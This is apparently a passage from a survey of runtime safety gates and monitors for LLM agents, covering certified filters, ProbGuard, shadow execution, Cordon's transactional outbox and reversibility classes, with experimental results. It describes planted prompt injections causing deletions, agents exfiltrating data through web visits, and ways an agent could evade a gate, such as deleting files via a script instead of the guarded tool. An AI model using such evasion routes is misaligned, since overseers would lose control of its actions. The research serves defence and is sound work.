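| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

None of the seven controllers caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes. With 95 percent confidence, each controller's rate of harm is at most 2 percent, and their average is at most 0.29 percent. Without the filter, the planted instruction worked on the largest model in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. The filter blocked the 39 injected deletions and nothing else, so the model's success rate did not change. The 3B model did better with the filter because it could try again after a blocked call.

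This is good evidence that one filter can serve different agents in an environment that fits the assumptions. There is little evidence here that real environments fit them, because Baheri and Wei designed both environments themselves, and the file system has only six tools. The models were also small and dated from 2024. The theorem would still hold for a stronger model, but that model might do harm in a way that no predicate describes, for instance by writing a script that deletes files without calling the delete tool.

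The table also grows quickly. Ten predicates and 20 call types would give 20,480 pairs, and 4,000 samples of each would require about 82 million logged calls. Many of the pairs might never come up, and a missing row does not invalidate the bound. But if any possible result of a call with a missing row leads to harm, the filter would probably have to forbid that call.

### When the predicates leave something out

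The Markov assumption fails if the predicates omit a fact that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei look for such omissions by checking whether the results of a call depend on the previous abstract state, given the current one. In the file system, none of the 15 rows with enough data showed a significant dependence. When they removed the predicate that records confirmation, four of the seven rows they could test showed a significant dependence.

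The test can expose a bad set of predicates, but passing it doesn't prove that the set is good, because the test covers only rows that the agent visited often and looks back only one step. Looking back further requires much more data. With the previous action added to the comparison, only two of the seven rows in the damaged file system still showed a dependence, and no row in the grid had enough data to test.

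Baheri and Wei also work out what a violation would cost. Let $\eta$ be the largest difference that the rest of the transcript can make to the probabilities in any row, measured in the same way as the radius. Over $T$ calls, the bound then rises by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, T \eta.$$

For a task of ten calls, $\eta = 0.01$ would add as much as 5 percentage points, the whole budget of the file system's filter. The test cannot detect dependence that small, because the largest measured difference could reach about 0.20 by chance even after the file system's data were shuffled to remove any real dependence. Engineers who want to rely on a small $\eta$ therefore have to justify it from their knowledge of the system.

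*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives a more general check of whether an agent's traces fit a Markov model. It compares a model that predicts the next state from the last one with a model that uses the last two, and tests how well the fitted model predicts the time until success on runs not used for fitting. The fit was acceptable on all seven sets of traces, but these were controlled, and the paper leaves raw traces from SWE-bench and τ-bench, two widely used agent benchmarks, for future work.

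A predicate can also be too coarse. "Has confirmation" does not record what the employee confirmed, so permission to delete one table might count as permission to delete another. *MENTOR* avoids this in its travel-booking example by tracking facts separately for each route, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit the agent to book a trip from Toronto to Montreal. *MENTOR* takes its rules from a written manual and needs no probabilities, but a fixed list of yes-or-no facts cannot keep a separate record for every table, customer or recipient that may come up.

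The theorem also does not cover mistakes in reading the facts. The simulated file system records whether the agent has confirmation, but in the shop, a program might have to interpret an employee's message, like the fallible judge in Ray's email example. If the program misread the message, the gate would look up the wrong list.

### A model of the agent's own behaviour

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt et al., 2025), a monitor first released as Pro2Guard, also reduces the situation to a few predicates and learns probabilities from logs, but it models how the agent and its environment behave together. Its table has a row for each abstract state and no column for the action. In a household example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off in 184 recorded steps and turned the stove on in 31 of them, so the table gives that change a probability of 16.85 percent.

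At each step, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the run will stay safe. If the probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning includes the rule at risk, the current facts and the predicted probability. The household tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Response to a predicted risk | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
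|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold prevented almost all unsafe behaviour but also most of the work. Warnings gave a better balance, although one run in seven was still unsafe.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also applied ProbGuard to a driving simulator whose controller was not a language model. It warned of every violation in seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds in advance. The longest warning came at a threshold of 0.7, but at that setting the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, the shortest of which would be too late to help.

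ProbGuard can in principle carry a statistical guarantee too. For the household tasks, getting the predicted probability within 0.1 of the true one, with 95 percent confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs, depending on the task. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 per task. They acknowledge that this is too few to certify the model and say they wanted to see whether the monitor was useful with realistic amounts of data. Their results are therefore evidence that ProbGuard gives useful warnings, but they don't guarantee that its probabilities are accurate.

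Even with enough data, the guarantee would apply to the agent that produced the logs. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The probabilities that ProbGuard learns are

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a),$$

so they mix the agent's choices with the environment's responses. Suppose a call causes harm half the time and the old model makes it in 1 percent of cases. The learned risk is 0.5 percent. If a new model makes the call in 40 percent of cases, the true risk is 20 percent, but the old table still predicts 0.5 percent. Baheri and Wei's table stores the 50 percent for the call itself, which does not change with the model.

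The monitor can have a similar effect even if the model stays the same. Ray proves that we cannot generally predict from an unguarded agent's logs what will happen once a gate starts to block its calls. Two systems can produce identical logs, yet after a block one stops safely while the other proposes a new violation. This affects ProbGuard's predictions, because its warnings change what the agent does next. Baheri and Wei's bound already allows for the worst possible reaction, so only the agent's usefulness remains uncertain.

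### When a certificate outlives the model

Companies replace their language models often, so a certificate that remains valid after the change would be valuable. Wan and colleagues show that this requires a gate that determines the whole set of permitted actions without relying on what the agent tells it, because a gate that tests each proposal separately is vulnerable to retries. They prove that the maximum probability of any agent getting an inadmissible action executed equals the probability that this set contains one.

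The agent must also have no other way to reach the tools, and the fallback needs its own certificate. For a task of $T$ steps, the probability of a violation is then at most

$$\Gamma + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t + \kappa.$$

$\Gamma$ is the probability that the gate's estimate of the state is ever wrong, $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability of an error in calculating the permitted set at step $t$, and $\kappa$ is the risk that the fallback's certificate leaves. None of these terms depends on the agent, provided a single bound on the error in the state estimate holds for every agent.

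Baheri and Wei's filter meets several of these conditions. Its lists are fixed before the agent proposes anything, so repeated attempts cannot increase the probability of error. List lookup is deterministic, so $\varepsilon_t$ is zero. The difficulty is $\Gamma$, which they leave out by assuming that the gate has access to the facts.

Small errors in the facts add up. Wan and colleagues note that 13 separate estimates, each correct 95 percent of the time, are all correct only 51 percent of the time if their errors are independent. The errors may also depend on the agent. If the gate used the agent's own summary to decide whether the employee had confirmed the DELETE, a new model that wrote more confident summaries would get more permissions. A record of the employee pressing a button would not depend on how the agent writes.

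Hidden facts can invalidate the certificate even when the gate reads every predicate correctly. Suppose the shop's old agent always looked for telephone orders before deleting an account, and the predicates do not record this check. The logs would then show that deletions of old accounts hardly ever remove a loyal customer. A new agent that skips the check would make the same type of call in the same abstract state but remove loyal customers much more often. The table's probabilities would no longer be correct, because they were estimated from deletions that followed the check. The old logs contain no other deletions, so the test for missing predicates could not reveal the problem from them.

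The shop could fix this by adding a predicate for the check, but only if someone realised that the check mattered. Logs from several agents would help, because they would be more likely to include deletions without the check. An experiment that varied the agent's behaviour on a copy of the database would also help.

Wan and colleagues describe three options for facts that the gate cannot determine at all. Engineers can rule out the dangerous possibility beforehand, for instance by removing the database rule that deletes invoices along with customers. The gate can permit only actions that are safe whether or not the rule exists, such as marking accounts inactive. If no such action is available, the gate has to hand control to the fallback.

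Even when a certificate remains valid for a new model, Baheri and Wei require the environment, tools, permissions, predicates and definition of harm to stay the same. On a business platform, an administrator can add a workflow at any time, and the existing logs would no longer reflect the system. The company would then have to identify every row that the change might affect and collect new results for it.

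## Trying the action in a copy, or holding back its effects

Baheri and Wei's logs go out of date when an administrator adds a workflow to the platform. A copy of the platform made afterwards contains the new workflow and runs it as the original would. Engineers can therefore run a proposed tool call on the copy and see what changes before deciding whether to run it on the real system. This method, *shadow execution*, needs no trained value function, world model or table of probabilities, because the software serves as its own dynamics model.

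Running a call can also correct a mistaken judgment made from reading it. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of whether language models make harmful tool calls, gives the example of a call that filters job candidates by a field that no record contains. A judge could reasonably label the call harmful, but it would do nothing. *Lumen-bench* therefore also ran the stored calls against a representative set of records.

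The other way to run software before committing to the result is a *transaction*. The runtime makes a task's changes provisionally, holds back emails and other outside effects, and finalizes everything only after a check. This is possible when the runtime can intercept every change and either undo or delay it, whereas shadow execution depends on engineers being able to build a copy that behaves like the real system.

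### One step on a copied power grid

*SiLR* applies shadow execution to an agent that controls a simulated power grid. Some of the grid's lines start out overloaded, and the agent has to clear the overloads with several tool calls that change device settings. The gate handles each proposed call as follows.

1. It confirms that the tool exists and that the settings are within bounds.
2. It copies the simulator in its current state and applies the call to the copy.
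3. It solves the power-flow equations, which give the load on every line once the grid has settled.
4. It compares the overloads in the copy with those in the live grid.
5. If no further line is overloaded and no existing overload is noticeably worse, it runs the call on the live grid. Otherwise the live grid stays as it was, and the agent may propose another call, up to three per step.

Let $S(s)$ be the set of overloaded lines in state $s$, $\sigma_i(s)$ the overload on line $i$, and $\hat{s}$ the state of the copy after the call. The test in the last step is then

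$$S(\hat{s}) \subseteq S(s) \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma_i(\hat{s}) \le \max\{1.05\,\sigma_i(s),\ \sigma_i(s) + 0.001\} \ \text{ for every } i \in S(s).$$

The 5 percent allowance exists because the agent can choose only certain settings. But the allowance compounds, so an overload could grow by about 48 percent over the eight steps of an episode without any single call failing the test.

The gate compares each line's overload separately because the total can fall while one line's overload grows. Suppose two lines are each overloaded by 10 units, and a call would change the overloads to 19 and 0.1. The total would fall from 20 to 19.1, so a gate that compared only totals would admit the call even though one overload would nearly double.

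Changing the score would not solve the problem. Suppose that in one state only line A is overloaded, by 2 units, and in another lines A and B are each overloaded by 0.9 units. Moving from the first state to the second overloads line B, while moving back more than doubles the overload on A. Under any single score, one of these states is at least as good as the other, so a gate that allows every move to an equal or better score allows at least one of these harmful moves.

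A gate for the shop's database could likewise count lost invoices, deleted active customers and broken references separately, so that repairing a hundred references could not offset the loss of one invoice.

### Why a gate can be too strict to allow recovery

The researchers compared several admission rules on calls proposed by Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. They ran seven episodes from each of three starting states, then five from each of 24 starting states.

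| The gate admits a call if | Recovered, 3 starting states | Recovered, 24 starting states |
|---|---|---|
| No overload remains afterwards | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| The total rises by at most 5% | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| No further line is overloaded | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
| No further line is overloaded and no overload is noticeably worse | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

The gate that admits only calls that clear every overload deadlocks, because each of these starting states needs more than one call to recover. It rejects the first call, which leaves the grid unchanged, so the next proposal fails for the same reason. A similar gate on a database would block the first repair of a half-finished job, because the database would still be inconsistent afterward.

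A gate based on the total fails for a different reason. It accepts the first proposal that lowers the total, even if it leads to a state from which the agent makes no further progress. A planning algorithm started from one such state cleared every overload, so the grid was still recoverable.

The advantage over the gate based on the total is smaller on the full set of starting states than the widely spaced results of 21 and 9 suggest. On the full set, the gate based on the total recovered 80 percent of the time. Most of the gain comes from forbidding new overloads. The line-by-line limit on existing overloads matters more when someone is trying to defeat the gate. In 120 cases designed to concentrate the overload on one line, the gate based on the total admitted 43 of the harmful calls, the gate that only forbade new overloads admitted 11, and the full rule admitted none.

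Each check took 17.5 to 30 milliseconds on one processor core, which is negligible compared with a language model's response time. The gate does not take the agent's prompt as input, so planted instructions can change what the agent proposes but not how the gate evaluates it.

All of this depends on the live system reaching the same state as the copy. In the experiments it always did, because the "live" grid was itself a deterministic simulator. On a real grid, the simulator could be wrong, just as the car's assumption about its brakes could be. In *ADMITBench*, which uses simulation to check a language model's advice to industrial plants, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) likewise say that a verdict holds only for the plant model, procedures and time horizon that the engineers encoded. A copy of a database is more likely to match the live system than a simulated grid is, since it can run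 the same program on the same data.

Unlike the original filter, SiLR simulates only one call and no backup policy, so it does not establish that the system can still return to a safe state. Its rule may also forbid recoveries that require something to get worse first. In all 689 recoverable states that combined overloads with voltage problems, some sequence of permitted calls still led to recovery. The rule may cause more problems in database work, where a migration often has to remove a constraint before it can move the data.

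### Holding back effects until the task is complete

A gate that tests calls one at a time can miss harm that comes from their combination. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that investigates a service failure. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the engineers' chat channel. Each step is routine, but together they may publish the key. The Cordon runtime sits between the agent and its tools and treats the whole task as one transaction.

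While the agent works, Cordon stages file edits in a shadow version of the workspace. The agent's later reads come from that version, so only the agent sees the edits. Cordon holds messages and other outside actions in an *effect outbox*. It also records which results the agent used to produce later ones, so a summary of the logs stays linked to the secret key even if the key's exact text no longer appears in it.

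At validation, Cordon checks the staged changes, the outbox and these links together. One rule forbids any chain of results that leads from a secret to an unauthorised destination. Another prevents untrusted input from changing sensitive files without approval. A person's approval covers only one action and one destination, and it expires after a limited time.

If the task passes, Cordon commits it by writing a list of the staged changes, moving them into the real workspace and then releasing the approved effects. If the task fails, Cordon aborts it by discarding the shadow version and cancelling the outbox. After a crash during a commit, Cordon uses the list to finish the commit or roll it back. It resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

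*Sandlock* (2026) offers a simpler dry run that covers only files. It stores everything a program writes in a separate layer, which the user can commit, discard or keep after the program exits.

### The DELETE as a transaction

Suppose the shop's agent deletes the old accounts and also emails each customer to confirm the closure. Most databases can run the DELETE provisionally. The gate opens a transaction, executes the command and counts the deleted customers and invoices, including any that the database's own deletion rules removed. It then commits the deletion or rolls it back. A rollback restores every row exactly, because the deletion never became final.

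For the email, however, the delay is the only protection. While the email waits in the outbox, Cordon can cancel it without anyone noticing. Once it has left, Cordon can only record what was sent and to whom, and the shop can at best send a correction.

Delaying external effects works for tasks that do all their internal work first and contact the outside world at the end. An agent that has to email a customer and act on the reply cannot work this way, because the customer cannot reply until the email is sent. The same problem arises when the next step needs a payment's confirmation number. Such a task has to be split into several transactions, and aborting a later one cannot undo the effects an earlier one released.

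An outbox could have held the call that deleted PocketOS's storage volume, since the call went to an outside provider. But the validation rules would still have had to flag the deletion as dangerous or require a person's approval.

Cordon's prototype would not handle the shop's DELETE without further work. Its shadow version covers files and some configuration settings, and the prototype blocks or flags tools that change anything else. The shop would have to connect Cordon to the database's own transactions. It would also have to keep them short, because other users can't change the affected rows until the transaction ends.

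### What Cordon stopped and what it cost

Chen, Dong and colleagues ran Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a risk, such as a routine-looking script that changes a sensitive configuration file. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing kinds of guardrail prevented 14 of these actions, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the damage was done. Cordon intercepted all 45 before anything became final.

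The same team built the workflows, wrote the rules and adapted the competing defences, and the workflows cover only five types of risk. The result shows that a transaction can expose these risks in time, but not that the rules would catch a type of harm their designers had not considered. In one workflow, for instance, Cordon aborted a cleanup because the number of staged deletions exceeded a threshold. Such a threshold would stop the shop's DELETE whether or not the accounts belonged to real customers.

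On harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it. It solved 90.0 percent of a subset of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it. In both cases, it solved every task in a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work.

The risky workflows took 25.6 seconds on average without Cordon. With Cordon, including the wait for approval, they took 31.4 seconds when the approver accepted every request and 23.6 seconds when the approver refused the risky ones. Cordon's own processing accounted for 22 to 23 percent of the time, not counting the wait for approval. The agent used about a quarter fewer tokens with Cordon, partly because a blocked task ends early, so this saving would probably not carry over to ordinary work, where there is nothing to block.

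In 15 trials with failed file edits, Cordon rolled back the damage in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Two standard commands in Git, the version-control program that many coding agents rely on, typically left 73 differences behind, and no task could continue afterwards. A more thorough Git cleanup let 12 of the 15 tasks continue but did not restore changed file permissions.

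### How quickly a copy can be made

Copying is practical only if it doesn't delay the agent. Full duplication is slow, so recent systems use *copy-on-write*, in which the copy shares the original's data and the system duplicates a piece of it only when one side changes that piece. This works well for agents because a single action usually changes little. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *DeltaBox* that one step of a coding agent changed about 12 percent of its memory and 0.005 percent of its files.

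Several groups have measured the result for different kinds of environment. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) introduces BranchFS, a file system that can branch. DeltaBox saves files and running programs together. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies a whole running session of a chip-design program, and *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) copies an entire desktop with its open windows.

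| System | What it measured | Time | Time with an older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BranchFS | Creating a branch of a file system | 0.3 ms | – |
| DeltaBox | Saving the state of a coding agent | 10.8 ms | 1,072 ms |
| DeltaBox | Returning to a saved state | 1.9 ms | 425 ms |
| TimeTravelContainer | Copying a chip-design session | 1.03 s | 86.5 s |
| TClone | Making 16 copies of a desktop | about 10 s | over 50 s |

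DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the language model, so saving doesn't delay the agent. Memory is a tighter limit than time. According to *BunshinRL* (2026), each copy made with CRIU, a standard Linux tool for saving and restoring programs, takes about one more gigabyte. Sharing also reduces memory use. Six copies of the chip-design session needed 12.2 gigabytes after each had made its own changes, compared with 27.9 without sharing.

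Most of these systems were built to let agents explore several solutions at once, and their tests measure speed rather than how much harm they prevent. The tests show that copying is fast enough for a gate to make a fresh copy before every risky call, at least for files and programs.

Large databases are harder to copy. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon, a database company, created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often. Duplicating a whole database for each branch would take far too many resources. In *BranchBench*, Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026) tested databases whose branches need fewer resources and found that none could support all of their agent workloads at scale. Reads from Neon's branches ran at almost normal speed, but the branches took 25 times as long to create as those of Dolt, a competitor. Dolt created branches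 almost instantly, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated.

These workloads include searches that create thousands of branches. A safety gate needs only one branch for each risky call and can discard it minutes later, so either database would probably be fast enough for the shop. However, the benchmark has one agent working alone, while the shop's database has many users.

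### Where the copy and the real system differ

Other users can change the real database between the test and the real command. The DELETE selects customers by their last login, so it may match different rows an hour later. *TomasuLLM* (2026) runs tool calls ahead of time so that the agent waits less. It shows that a gate that relies on an earlier run would first have to confirm that the agent still chooses the same action, the data that the call read is current, the reported result matches, and the effects still apply.

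Rejecting every call whose data has changed would be too cautious, because a busy shop's database is always changing. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) tests gates on pairs of cases in which the same kind of change occurs after the proposal, but makes the action hazardous in one case and makes no difference in the other. The gate should therefore recheck the facts on which its approval depended. The shop could also replace the DELETE's date condition with the exact customer numbers from the test. The command then couldn't remove any other customers, but it could still remove one who had placed an order by telephone since the test.

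Outside services are a larger gap. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces how a single web request can start background jobs, call other companies' services, write files and change a database. The shop can copy only the parts it runs. Huang and colleagues close all outside connections when they copy a desktop, because a remote server cannot treat two copies as the same client. They do not roll back emails or payments, and Dong and colleagues also leave changes to remote databases in place. Wang and Zheng propose holding back all outside effects until the commit, as Cordon does, but had not built this.

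Engineers can put a stand-in for the payment provider into the copy. The stand-in returns whatever its author expected the provider to return, so the gate still relies on a prediction for that part of the system.

If the copy holds the password for the real mail server, testing the agent's emails will send them, but without the password the call fails at login and the test cannot show what would have happened next. The copy also contains the customers' personal data, which the shop must protect as carefully as the original. Scrambling the data would reduce the risk of exposing it but might change which rows the DELETE matches. Huang and colleagues limit the exposure by recording what each application needs when a person uses it and giving the agent's copy access to little else. This method works less well for installing software or changing system settings, which need broad and irregular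 access.

A copy may omit parts of even the company's own systems. DeltaBox saves the project folder and the agent's running programs, but all branches share the files elsewhere on the machine, and a rollback does not restore them. A small or idle copy of the database also would not show that the DELETE locks the production tables for several minutes at the busiest time of day.

Finally, a test shows only what happens while it runs. If a missing customer record would make the nightly billing job fail, a one-minute test in the afternoon will not reveal the problem. Engineers can advance the copy's clock and run the job early, but they have to know which jobs matter.

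## Asking whether the action can be undone

Even a gate that can test calls on a copy still has to predict some of their consequences. Some researchers think it needs to predict only whether someone could repair the result if the call was a mistake. Nobody would then have to define the failure set in advance. For example, if the shop can restore every deleted account, it can decide afterwards which ones it wanted to keep.

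*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) points out that the idea has precedents in reinforcement learning. Learned reset policies keep an agent out of states that it cannot reliably leave, and relative-reachability penalties discourage it from cutting itself off from states it could still reach. Both methods shape how an agent learns, whereas a gate has to judge calls from an agent that is already trained.

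### Five classes of tool call

An action is *reversible* if someone can restore the earlier state, *compensable* if they can only offset its effects, and *irreversible* if they can do neither. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi extended this division to five Reversibility Classes. A class describes a call that works as requested, and it depends on the *principal*, the person or account whose existing permissions the recovery would use.

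| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | The principal puts the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
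| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without approval |

R1 has three requirements. A complete record of the earlier state must exist before the call, the principal must be able to restore that state without help, and no outside party must have seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first requirement.

*CoAgent* (2026) coordinates several agents working on the same data. Each of its tools has a script that runs just before the action and saves whatever an undo would need. Before a command that deletes a whole database, for example, the script saves the structure and every row, because nothing could rebuild them afterwards.

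A single tool can be harmless or destructive depending on its arguments. Each tool therefore starts with the class of its broadest effect, and a list of rules assigns lower classes to narrower uses. A rule must match a specific safe form, because a call can be harmful without containing an alarming keyword. Even a query that begins with SELECT, the SQL command for reading, can call a function that changes data. Any call that no record or trusted description covers gets class R4.

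Applied to the shop, the scheme gives these results:

| Call | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List the tables | R0 | It only reads |
| Let the agent's account delete customers | R3 | It changes access rights, which are always at least R3 |
| Delete the old customers | R4, or R1 with a saved copy | The database cannot undo a committed deletion by itself |
| Email the customers that their accounts are closed | R4 | No backup can make them forget the message |

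To lower the DELETE to R1, the shop has to declare what data it will save, how it would restore that data and how long it will keep the copy. The gate must confirm before each call that the copy exists, and the call reverts to R4 if saving fails. The copy must also cover everything the call changes. Saving the customer rows would not justify R1 if the DELETE also removed invoices or started a workflow that cancelled subscriptions. The shop therefore still has to know what the command affects, which is a large part of the forecast this approach was meant to avoid.

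### Are the labels right?

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. They put 333 in R0, for tools that change nothing, and 115 in R4, for tools whose effects are irreversible. The other 88 fell into the three classes in between. More than half of the tools that change anything were therefore classed as irreversible.

An AI system helped draft these labels. To check the labels, Sufi reviewed 150 tools, rated 148 of them, and agreed with the registry on 75. The table breaks down the ratings by the registry's label.

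| Registry label | Tools rated | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The R1 row matters most because R1 is the only class in which the suggested policy lets an agent change something without asking first or staying within a budget. Sufi agreed with only one of the 31 R1 labels. Waghmare and Sufi warn that the match rate doesn't measure accuracy. Sufi, a coauthor, approved most ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them, and some disagreements came from different assumptions about who might observe a change or who could reverse it. But if a label depends so heavily on such assumptions, it is a weak reason to let an agent act alone.

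A filter could instead rely on the hints that tool makers can attach to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Classes derived from these hints differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints. Ten tools labelled irreversible in the registry had a read-only hint, and no hint marks actions that can be compensated for. The registry's labels are still drafts, so these disagreements do not show which source is right.

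The classifier gave the expected class in all 738 checks, which shows that it follows its rules. The expected answers came from those rules, so the checks could not reveal a mistaken rule.

### How often the gate would interrupt

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs and counted the calls for which a gate would have requested approval. The runs came from AgentDojo and τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025. The main version of the gate included a *session guard*. Once the agent has read any data, the guard classifies as R4 any call that could send data out, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list.

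Attackers had achieved their goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the success could be traced to a particular call.

| Gate | Attack calls stopped for approval (of 29) | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Asks only about high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Asks about every call that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Classes with session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

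The gate with the session guard stopped all 29 attack calls, against 18 for the simple rule of asking about every write. All 11 additional stops came from treating web visits as possible leaks, since a request to a website can carry data out. When web visits counted as ordinary reads, the classes did no better than the simple rule, so separating restorable changes from compensable ones did not contribute to the improvement.

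The classes also did not reduce interruptions. The gate would have requested approval about 1.6 times per harmless run, almost exactly as often as the simple rule. Only 119 of the 770 successful harmless runs would have finished without a request. Saving files beforehand would have helped little, because only 15 of the 59 calls that appended to a file met the conditions for R1, and only one of those was in a harmless run.

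A replay also cannot show what happens after the gate prompts the user for approval. Users might approve an attack, or the agent might find another way to finish the task after a refusal, so Waghmare and Sufi make no claim about how much harm the gate would prevent.

### Trying the undo

A recovery procedure can restore the earlier state and still destroy someone's work. Waghmare and Sufi showed this with a text file that an agent edited and a colleague then edited. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit, each on four versions of the file, and the results were the same for all four versions.

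| What the colleague did | Restore the saved file | Restore only if nobody has edited it since | Merge the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Edited another paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | File left alone | Only the agent's edit removed |
| Edited the same line | Colleague's edit lost | File left alone | File left alone |

The cautious methods never destroyed later work, but they sometimes left the mistake for a person to correct. When the experimenters made it impossible to save the file, the gate withheld the edit.

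They then tested six tools for Git and SQLite, a small database program, in 16 situations. Undoing an ordinary Git commit worked. But when the commit completed a merge, the same undo lost the markers that record an unfinished merge. If a colleague had committed something in the meantime, the undo removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Because of these failures, the registry's R1 label for Git's commit tool should apply only under certain conditions.

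In SQLite, deleting a newly created table usually restored the database. But if the new table had numbered its rows automatically, the deletion left an empty internal table behind, so the registry labels table creation R2. If someone had since added a row to the new table, the deletion destroyed that row, even though the database then looked as it had before the agent acted.

The test closest to the shop's DELETE used a command that changes existing rows. SQLite's rollback command could not undo the change because it was already committed. A reverse command using the saved old values restored the row, even when someone had since edited a different row. If someone had edited the same row, the reverse command changed nothing, which preserved the newer value. Saving the exact rows therefore lets the shop recover without losing new orders, which restoring last night's copy would erase, but the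 shop has to know which rows to save.

Even a trivial action can be hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. When the experimenters closed a browser tab with an unsaved draft in a plain text box and then reopened it, the draft came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. The browsers' versions and settings also differed, so the choice of browser may not explain the different results.

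All these cases were hand-picked, so they show how recovery can fail but not how often. The later edits also came one at a time. On a busy database, someone could change a row between the gate's last check and the restore, and Waghmare and Sufi did not test that.

### Searching for a sequence of inverse calls

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that searches for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed action, which a fixed label doesn't provide. An expert first records how the effect of each tool could be reversed. The gate then combines these entries with the current state of the database and scores each step of the recovery. In the table, $w$ is the expert's confidence in the entry and $c$ is the size of the loss, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

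| What the entry records | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool undoes the effect exactly | $w$ |
| The tool can reverse its own effect under some condition | $w$ if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| A further call makes up for the effect at a loss | $w(1-c)$ |
| The call uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The call has an outside effect, such as sending an email | 0 |

The score of a whole recovery sequence $\pi$ is that of its weakest step $u$,

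$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u),$$

and the gate blocks the proposed call if no complete sequence reaches 0.80.

Suppose an airline's agent proposes to add a bag to a reservation and then move the passenger to a later flight. The search starts with the most recent change. The agent could undo the flight change by rebooking the original flight and paying the difference in fare, which scores 0.855 with $w = 0.95$ and $c = 0.10$. It could then remove the bag by calling the baggage tool again, which scores 0.99. The full recovery sequence scores 0.855, so the gate allows both changes. If the agent also proposed to email the passenger a voucher, the score would fall to 0, and the gate would block the request and give the email as the reason.

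This reason is easier to check than a language model's general opinion that a call looks risky. But the score doesn't account for how losses add up. Ten changes that each score 0.855 pass as easily as one, although undoing all of them could take ten times as much work. POLAR calculates a total loss, but uses it only to choose among sequences that have already passed.

Exact inverses are also rare. If an agent cancels a reservation and books it again, the new reservation has a different number, so the airline's entries contain no exact inverse. The shop would have the same problem if it recreated a deleted customer under a new number, because earlier invoices would still refer to the old number.

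Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six agents and compared it with a critic adapted from InferAct, an earlier method. The critic uses GPT-4o-mini to judge each proposed change in two stages. The table gives the average task score, from 0 to 1, across the six agents.

| Domain | No gate | Language-model critic | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Retail | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
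| Telecom | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

POLAR scored higher than the critic for all six agents in the airline domain, but in only 8 of the 18 combinations of agent and domain overall. It also scored higher than having no gate in 8 of the 18. It mostly helped the weaker agents. With POLAR, Qwen3-8B's airline score rose from 0.351 to 0.462, while that of Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest agent, fell from 0.660 to 0.541. In retail, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because they have effects outside the database, although customers may have good reason to request them.

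Another test casts doubt on what the search contributes. When POLAR could use only exact inverses, it blocked nearly every change in the airline tasks, which have no such inverses. Qwen3-8B's airline score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Blocking nearly every change therefore did as well as the search, perhaps because some tasks are best solved by changing nothing.

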